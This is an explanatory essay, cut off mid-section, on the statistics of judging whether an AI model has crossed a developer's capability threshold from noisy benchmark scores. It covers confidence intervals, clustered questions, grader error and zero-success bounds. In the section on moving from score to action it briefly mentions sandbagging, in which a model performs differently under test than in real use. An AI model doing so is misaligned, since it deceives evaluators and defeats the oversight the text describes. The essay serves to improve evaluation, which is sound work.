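# Detecting when an AI capability threshold is crossed from noisy, overlapping benchmark scores

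## Capability, benchmark and threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or some other action. The companies that build the most advanced AI models (the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT) have published such thresholds since 2023. These thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to very large harm, such as designing biological weapons, breaking into well-defended computer systems or speeding up AI research itself. Such abilities cannot be measured directly, so evaluators test the model and infer from its scores what it can do and whether it has reached the threshold.

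Many of these tests are benchmarks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines benchmarks as standardised tests that quantify capabilities so that they can be compared across models and over time. In practice, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. One of the report's examples is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that touch on what a malicious actor might want to know. The test is only a proxy because, even if a model answers every question correctly, it remains unclear how much closer that knowledge would bring anyone to a weapon.

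### Score, capability and danger line

Discussions of AI testing often conflate three quantities. The observed score is the model's test result. The latent capability is the model's underlying ability. The danger line is the point on the measured scale that corresponds to the capability threshold. A developer can observe only the score and has to estimate the other two, usually with less evidence for the position of the danger line.

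Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object to the habit of treating the score as if it were the capability. A benchmark result, they argue, is an inference, and it presupposes some theory of what being capable at a task means. The simplest such theory comes from the testing of people. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, treats an observed score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

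The error averages zero over repeated tests and is unrelated to the test-taker's ability. Nearly all current benchmark results depend on this model, usually implicitly, because they are simple averages of right and wrong answers.

Jo and Wilson think that AI systems break the assumption about error. A model's answers shift with the wording of a question, with the settings that govern how randomly it picks its words, and with the text that surrounds the question. These shifts are systematic, so each needs a term of its own:

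observed score = true score + wording effect + settings effect + context effect + error

A longer test shrinks the final term. It doesn't reduce the effects of settings and context, which are the same for every question in a run, and it may not reduce the effect of wording much, because a benchmark normally contains only one hand-written phrasing of each question. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the prompting, tools, training and computing budget they use to try to bring out what a model can do. Two teams that elicit differently can get different scores from the same model, even if both scores are perfectly repeatable.

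### Why a continuous quantity has a line

Capability increases gradually, so a model need not change abruptly when it crosses a threshold. A model just below the threshold is about as dangerous as one just above it. Developers set thresholds anyway because their decisions are less gradual. They release a model or hold it back, and they continue a training run or stop it. To commit to such actions in advance, a developer has to specify what will trigger each one.

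Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has since described the principle behind it as "if-then" commitments, under which, if a model exceeded certain capability levels, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, for instance against misuse or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum also listed frameworks from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

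A superseded version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed stricter safeguards before deployment. Anthropic therefore had to estimate how far a model was from a threshold, which is harder than judging whether the model had crossed it. The original policy had mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for further growth of the model. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not yet predict such margins with confidence.

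OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical, the level for qualitatively new kinds of threat, also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### Three current thresholds

Legislators set the drink-driving limit in the unit a breath test measures, so a police officer can compare the reading with the limit on the spot. AI developers do not define their capability thresholds in terms of benchmark scores, as three current examples show.

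Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, equipped with tools but without human help, it can find and build zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers.) A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only the goal. The threshold does not put a figure on "many", define "hardened" or limit the time or money the model may use. OpenAI has been revising the framework (reported in August by Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still applied the Critical level when it designated its model Astra in September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

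Anthropic's second chemical and biological threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A lower threshold covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The policy gives the example of a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model's help would let this team complete the whole path from design to deployment. If no AI models were better than the best of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world to do this.

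That text dates from May 2026. Before then, the threshold referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification made to track the threat better, and it may well be one. Still, rewording a threshold can change which models count as having crossed it, even if the models and their scores stay the same.

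Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the closest to being numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative condition is that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities overall, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

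In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. These gains multiply, so two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, and "double the rate" means reaching roughly 81 within one year. The rate refers to progress in capabilities, so doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself. The condition also covers what the company expects, so Anthropic can declare the threshold met before any model has shown the effect. It did so in November 2026, based on expected future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

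The "two" in this threshold is a ratio between speeds of progress in the world. None of the three thresholds refers to a benchmark or a score. OpenAI intends this, and explains in its framework that a threshold states in concrete terms what a model could do by itself or help a person to do, while evaluations only indicate when a model may have reached it. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

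Thresholds written as descriptions of harm stay relevant for longer than those written as benchmark scores. Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, and developers move to a harder one. A threshold of "85% on test X" would then have to change too. The drawback of a description is that somebody has to translate it into a position on a scale each time.

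In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested a more numerical basis for thresholds shared by all developers: perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OpenAI did not propose a value for any threshold, and a shared measure would not by itself show at what value a model becomes dangerous. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

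### Error in a score, and two kinds of mistake

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model answers 60 of them correctly. On another 100 similar questions, it would probably score slightly differently. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's long-run score, which is the score it would reach on an endless supply of such questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error here is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the measured score, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. About 95% of intervals built this way would contain the long-run score. With 400 questions and the same 60% score, the standard error halves and the interval runs from about 55% to 65%.

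A narrow interval locates the model's performance on this kind of question, under these settings, but it can leave open which side of the threshold the model's capability is on. Suppose a large group of models with capability just below the threshold all take the same benchmark, and their scores form a bell curve centered on 55. The scores of a second group, just above the threshold, form a bell curve centered on 65. If the standard deviation, or typical scatter, is 10 points in both groups, the two curves overlap over most of their width and cross at 60.

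The height of each curve at a given score is a likelihood, meaning how probable that score is if the model belongs to that group. At 60 the likelihoods are equal, so the score doesn't favour either answer. At 75 the upper curve is clearly higher, but the lower curve is still above zero. The likelihood ratio, which is the upper curve's height divided by the lower curve's, measures how strongly a score supports the model being over the threshold. The probability that the model is over the threshold depends on both this ratio and how plausible that was before the test.

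An evaluator who must answer yes or no has to pick a cut-off score, and can then make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is declaring the threshold crossed when it is not, and a miss, which is failing to declare it crossed when it is. With the cut-off at 60, the evaluator in this example raises a false alarm for 31% of the models just below the threshold and misses 31% of those just above it. Lowering the cut-off to 50 reduces misses to 7% but raises false alarms to 69%. No cut-off makes both rates small, because moving it does not change how much the two groups' scores overlap on the test.

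Adding more questions would reduce the error rates only slightly. The limited number of questions would by itself produce about 5 points of scatter, and the other sources together nearly 9. The total is 10 because independent sources of scatter add up as squares. The other sources are wording, settings, and the different strengths of models with equal overall ability. Four times as many questions would cut both error rates at the middle cut-off from 31% to 29%, and unlimited questions would cut them to 28%.

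A single high figure can also hide both kinds of mistake. Jo and Wilson draw a comparison with a program that detects a rare disease. Such a program is useful to the extent that it finds real cases and avoids false alarms, and overall accuracy can be misleading about both. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time.

### From score to action

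Deciding what to do about a model involves inferring its capability from its score, judging the danger from that capability, and choosing an action based on the danger. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the other two are sound.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's capability. It is too high if the model saw the questions during training, and too low if the model refuses to answer on safety grounds or the evaluators elicit its capabilities poorly. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. OpenAI also watches for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than in real use. To address it, OpenAI either uses elicitation that overcomes the problem or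 makes a deliberately cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

Inferring danger from capability requires a theory of how the harm would come about. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of testing closer to the harm than a general benchmark does. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and evaluators check whether the model supplies it. If the experts have picked the wrong skill, a reassuring result means little. A threat simulation doesn't depend on picking the right skill. Novices work through a harmless stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare their success. These simulations take people and time, and they still have to resemble a real attack. Inferring danger from capability also still requires judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided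 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A correct finding of danger leads to the right action only if the duty to act is clear and binding. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and the company itself judges when it has done so. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has had two lists for each threshold, one of what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter measures are mostly on the second list, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

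## What one noisy score says about a threshold

Suppose that models just below a capability threshold answer 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly in the long run, and that models just above it answer 60% correctly. A new model gets 56 out of 100 questions right. This score is closer to 60 than to 50, so it is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. The evidence is weak, though. If the answers are independent, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5, meaning that a model just above the threshold is only about 1.5 times as likely to get this score as a model just below it.

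Each correct answer has a probability of 0.6 if the model is above the threshold and 0.5 if it is below, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 above and 0.5 below, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.8. For 56 right answers and 44 wrong ones:

likelihood ratio = 1.2⁵⁶ × 0.8⁴⁴ ≈ 1.5

A model above the threshold is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to score 56 as a model below it. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the test (the posterior odds) are the odds before it multiplied by this likelihood ratio. If the evaluator had put the chance that the model was above the threshold at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

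| Correct answers out of 100 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being above the threshold, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 55 | 0.99 | 20% |
| 56 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 60 | 7.5 | 65% |
| 65 | 57 | 93% |

At a score of 55 the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. Each additional correct answer multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so the evidence quickly gets stronger as scores move away from 55. But about a quarter of the models in either group would score between 53 and 57, where the ratio stays between 0.4 and 2.3.

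A second evaluator who started at 50% would end at 60% after the same score of 56. The two evaluators can agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold.

The ratio depends on how differently the two kinds of model perform, so a high score alone is not evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. An attack that works on 90% of attempts against high-risk models is uninformative if it works equally often against models of acceptable risk. Kaur adds that relabelling, averaging or reformatting the results after the test cannot increase the evidence in them.

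### More questions

If the model had taken ten times as many questions and got 560 of 1,000 right, the percentage would be the same but the likelihood ratio would be about 50. The evaluator who started at 20% would then be at 93%.

That conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first is that the model's long-run score is either 50% or 60%. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a score of 56% is nearly four standard errors above 50% and more than two and a half below 60%. Neither value fits the score well, and the ratio of 50 means only that 60% fits better than 50% does.

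Capability is continuous, so an evaluator can instead spread the prior belief over all possible long-run scores and calculate the probability that the model's long-run score is above 55%, the midpoint. If every score from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, that probability is 45%. It rises to 57% after 56 correct answers out of 100, and to 74% after 560 out of 1,000. A likelihood ratio of between 3 and 4 would produce the rise from 45% to 74%. The same data therefore look much less decisive when the evaluator allows for the model being close to 55%.

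The second assumption is that the questions are independent, and on many benchmarks they aren't.

### Questions that come in groups

A reading test may include ten questions about one passage, and a programming test may include dozens of tasks from one software project. A model that fails one item in such a group is more likely to fail the others, so another item from the same group adds less information than one from a different group.

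Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if questions in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model's result on one question settles its result on the rest of the group. When each group has m questions, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor called the design effect:

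design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 1,000 questions consist of 100 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.27. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.27, or about 3.4, so the 1,000 questions carry as much information as about 290 independent ones. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio shrinks by roughly the same factor, so the ratio of 50 falls to about 3. The evaluator who started at 20% ends at 44% instead of 93%. This is an approximation because it treats the grouped test as a shorter independent test with the same percentage score. An exact calculation would require data on how much results vary from group to group for models on each side of the threshold.

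A design effect of this size is realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that allow for groups of related questions with ones that ignore them. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that each appear in several languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, a design effect of about 3.5. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, it was three times the naive one, a design effect above 9. On RACE-H, the difference was only 10%.

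Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well the formula predicts the scatter of real evaluation results. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by filling templates with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from a small open model's results. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the model's score on the full pool of problems only 51% of the time.

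The intraclass correlation for these templates was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. If the 100 questions in the opening example were grouped this way, a score of 60 would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 7.5. Writing more variants of the same templates adds little precision. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

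Groups matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu found a typical correlation of 0.037 there, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. An evaluator therefore cannot apply one benchmark's design effect to another. The correlation also varied between AI systems on the same benchmark.

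Widening the confidence intervals by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from separate data, restored their coverage on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples to between 93% and 98%. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals' coverage was as low as 76%. This shortfall matters for threshold decisions because taking the best of several attempts is a standard way to elicit a dangerous capability.

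### Estimating uncertainty from little data

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often short, because experts have to write the tasks and a single attempt can be expensive. The usual 95% interval, two standard errors to either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell-shaped scatter only when the number of questions is large. Miller recommends this method, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with between 3 and 100 questions, from models whose true accuracy they had chosen. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and on shorter tests they contained it less often.

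The method breaks down completely at the extremes. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew that the model would never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every long-run accuracy under which the observed score would be unsurprising. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts from equal belief in every accuracy performs about as well. (The opposite extreme, a score of zero, matters for ruling a capability out and needs its own treatment.)

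The choice between these formulas matters little in the middle of the range. For 60 correct answers out of 100, the ordinary and Wilson intervals both run from about 50% to about 69%. The drop from 95% to 92.5% is also small compared with the drop to 51% that Qiu found when the evaluator ignores groups.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate when a small sample is also grouped, because an evaluator with results from only two or three groups can hardly tell how much groups differ. A common remedy, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly redraws whole groups from the existing results to see how much the score changes. When Qiu applied it to samples of 40 tasks from just two software projects, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because there was no other project to draw.

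Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, instead prefer a hierarchical Bayesian model. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes how it simultaneously estimates the AI model's ability, the differences between groups of questions and the differences between repeated attempts. The estimate for each group draws partly on the other groups' results, so the estimate for a group with only a few questions stays close to the average unless its results clearly show otherwise. The method can produce stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

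A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared this hierarchical approach with the cluster bootstrap and with two methods that ignore groups. The two methods that ignore groups gave biased estimates that could make two models look different when they were not. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, as the amount of data changed, the estimated benefit of additional reasoning shifted four times as much under the cluster bootstrap as under the hierarchical model. The follow-up promotes the same software package as the original work, so independent tests would be welcome. The hierarchical approach also requires the evaluator to specify prior beliefs and a structure for the data, and either can be wrong.

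### False alarms and misses

A likelihood ratio describes the evidence in one result after the test. Before the test, an evaluator may want to know how often it will lead to the wrong answer. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, expresses this through a single number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = distance between the two groups' average scores / standard deviation of the scores within a group

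If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies midway between them, the false-alarm and miss rates are equal and depend only on d′.

| Separation d′ | False alarms | Misses | Independent questions needed for averages of 50% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 25 |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 100 |
| 3 | 7% | 7% | 225 |

The last column assumes that the choice of questions is the only source of scatter. The 100-question test then has a d′ of 2, because its averages are 10 points apart and its standard deviation is about 5 points. Even if the questions were independent, the test would misclassify roughly one model in six on each side of the threshold.

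A larger d′ also lets an evaluator reduce one kind of error with a smaller increase in the other. At a d′ of 2, an evaluator who wants to miss only 5% of the models above the threshold has to lower the cut-off from 55 to about 52, which raises a false alarm for 36% of those below. At a d′ of 3, the same miss rate produces false alarms for only 9%. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

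Standard practice in experimental science tolerates more misses than false alarms. Miller's sample-size formula, for example, is conventionally set to allow 5% false alarms and 20% misses. With those rates and some plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. Allowing more misses than false alarms makes sense for researchers who are wary of announcing an improvement that isn't there, but someone checking for a dangerous capability might well want the reverse.

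All of these figures depend on the 10-point gap. The number of questions needed rises with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires four times as many questions. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold at 25% correct answers and ask whether 24.9% would be harmless and 25.1% risky. Telling those two scores apart with a 7% error rate in each direction would take more than 400,000 independent questions, far more than any real benchmark has. They conclude that evaluators need probabilistic criteria for close calls, which can't be decided from a single percentage.

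### Which noise shrinks

The calculations so far have mostly treated the choice of questions as the only source of noise. A score also varies with the model's answers from run to run, the grader's mistakes, and the evaluators' choice of prompt and tools. Adding questions reduces only some of this variation.

| Source of noise | More questions | Repeated runs on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Shrinks, if they come from new groups | No effect |
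| Run-to-run variation | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Grader's random mistakes | Shrink | Shrink, if the grader errs independently each time |
| Grader's consistent leniency or strictness | No effect | No effect |
| Prompt and tool set-up | No effect | No effect, unless the set-up varies between runs |

Statistical theory can justify inferring a model's long-run performance from its score if the conditions listed in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) are met. The questions must be independent of the model, which rules out questions it saw in training. They must also be drawn independently from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the inference applies only to other questions of the same kind. Any claim about a wider capability needs further assumptions and separate evidence for them.

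**Run-to-run variation.** Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of every benchmark with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of results varied by less than one point. The largest variation, a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, came on a test with just 100 questions.

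Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, up to a point. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. The random choice of words then accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and the choice of questions for one-third. On a 100-question test, four answers per question would reduce the standard deviation from 5 points to 3.5, and no number of answers could reduce it below 2.9. Because repeated answers to the same question are correlated, ten answers to each of 100 questions give the same precision in this case as one answer to each of 250 independent questions. An evaluator who treats them as 1,000 independent answers will be badly overconfident.

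In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, comparing two models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Much of that gain is unavailable when an evaluator compares one model with a threshold. Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels out. A threshold has no answers to individual questions, so evaluators could pair results this way only if they had a reference model that they knew to be exactly at the threshold.

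**Prompt and tool set-up.** This source of variation includes Jo and Wilson's terms for wording, settings and context. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) adds several easily overlooked choices, including the version of the model behind a web service, the rule for retrying failed calls and the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Set-up can have large effects. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which, on 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of prompts with the same meaning tended to reverse the ranking of the models. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) recommends spreading repeated runs over different configurations, including different hardware, so that some of the variation from the set-up averages out. This suits estimates of typical performance better than estimates of what a determined user could get from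 the model, which depend more on the best set-up than on the average one.

**Grader error.** On tasks with open-ended answers, the grader is often another language model. Suppose it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A model that truly answers 50% correctly will then score 52.5% on average, and one that answers 60% correctly will score 61%. The gap between the two models narrows from 10 points to 8.5, and the midpoint moves from 55% to nearly 57%.

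For the model that scored 56 out of 100, the likelihood ratio is now 0.76 instead of 1.5, so the score is slight evidence that the model has not crossed the threshold. An undetected grader error distorts the result more when the test has more questions. At 560 out of 1,000, an evaluator who trusts the grader calculates odds of 50 to 1 in favour of a crossing, but the correct odds are about 15 to 1 against.

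To correct for this, evaluators need to estimate the grader's error rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) presents a statistical framework that assesses the grader and answers the main research question in one analysis. A software package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not apply its correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Even 50 labels leave the error rate quite uncertain. If people check 50 wrong answers and find that the grader passed five, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 points. The expected score of a model that gets half the questions right is then uncertain by about 2 points, and adding benchmark questions will not reduce that uncertainty unless people also mark more answers.

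## When a low score can rule a capability out

A single working exploit shows that a model can build one, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because the evaluators may have used a poor prompt, made too few attempts or stopped the run too early. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) formalizes the same asymmetry. Each test has some probability of detecting a given level of danger, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level detected. The estimate is too low whenever the model can reach a higher level that the tests miss.

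Developers still have to argue that a model lacks a capability, because their frameworks set fewer requirements for models below a threshold. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the usual reasoning, which it calls an inability argument, that the model could not do the harmful thing even if nobody tried to stop it. The developer breaks the capability into component skills, sets tasks for each skill, estimates the probability that the model can solve each task, and combines the estimates. Occasionally no test is necessary. The architecture and training data of GPT-2, a text model from 2019, are enough to show that it cannot process audio. The design of a current general-purpose model is not enough to show that it lacks hacking or laboratory skills, so the argument has to rest on the model's failed attempts.

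### No successes at all

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of failures would be surprising, so the evaluator can look for the largest p at which the run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in medicine in 1983. With no successes in 520 attempts, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one success in 174 attempts.

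| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

The probability that this particular model is below a 95% confidence bound also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

A bound of 0.57% is much more reassuring if an attacker gets one try than if they get many. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made 400 independent attempts, and could tell when one had worked, would have a 90% chance of at least one success. The first rows of the table matter most in practice because evaluators often make only a handful of attempts at an expensive task, and five failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time.

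The attempts also have to be independent. If the prompts come from one template or the attempts repeat one task, the true bound is higher because of the design effect. For example, a hundred failures at one exploit show little about how likely the model is to succeed at a different one.

### How far a clean result can shift belief

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Kaur uses the zero-success calculation to set a limit on what a test can show. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but the paper contributes a way for a laboratory to calculate, before running a test, what it could claim if it saw no successes.

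Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, meaning the share of test prompts that produce a harmful answer. Under the hypothesis of elevated risk the rate is p. Under the hypothesis of acceptable risk it is half of that. When n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which any single result could shift the odds within a given testing budget. The strongest evidence of safety is a result with no harmful answers, because each harmful answer raises the odds of elevated risk. Suppose a model would answer harmfully 1% of the time if risk were elevated and 0.5% of the time if it were not. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of almost 14, and an evaluator who started at a 20% probability would end below 2%.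 With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.3, and the same evaluator would end at 16%.

Solving the formula for n gives what Kaur calls a claims ladder. These are the numbers of independent prompts, all without a harmful answer, that each claim requires:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of elevated risk halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
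| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of elevated risk fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of elevated risk fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the harm rate. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of these rates. Where a danger might be that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark.

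The figures also depend on treating half the rate as acceptable. If the alternative were a model that never produced a harmful answer, a tenfold shift at a 1% rate would take 230 prompts instead of 458. A clean result distinguishes the two hypotheses less well when the alternative is a model at half the rate, because that model would also often give at least one harmful answer during the test.

One of Kaur's main findings is that, with 520 prompts and a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. Here a single harmful answer is also evidence for acceptable risk, as Kaur notes later, because a model at elevated risk would be expected to give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three. The finding therefore doesn't show that a clean test can outweigh a proven failure. When the question is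 whether a model can produce an output at all, one reproduced success is close to decisive, and a clean result on rare events shows almost nothing.

Kaur then applied the calculation to eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. At a 1% harm rate, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are that large. At 0.1%, a model would produce a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 12% of the time on the largest suite. Showing that one model is safer than another is harder still. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,700 prompts for each model, more than any of the suites contains.

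The audit uses the suites' actual sizes but assumes the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses harmless requests to check whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test. The results therefore show how much evidence tests of these sizes could provide, but don't rank the suites by quality. Incomplete reporting by developers may be a bigger obstacle. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

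A harm rate also doesn't measure latent capability, because it depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the model's training to refuse. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous substance but refuses every request has a harm rate of zero. The same formulas work for capability if evaluators count solved tasks as successes and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, though they still bound only the success rate under one testing procedure.

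### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

If a model succeeds at its first two attempts, or fails its first fifty, the remaining attempts in a fixed-length test may not change the conclusion. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates the likelihood ratio after each attempt and stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits.

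Suppose that a success rate of 10% on some task would be dangerous and that 2% would be acceptable, and that the evaluator will tolerate 5% false alarms and 5% misses. Wald's limits follow from the error rates:

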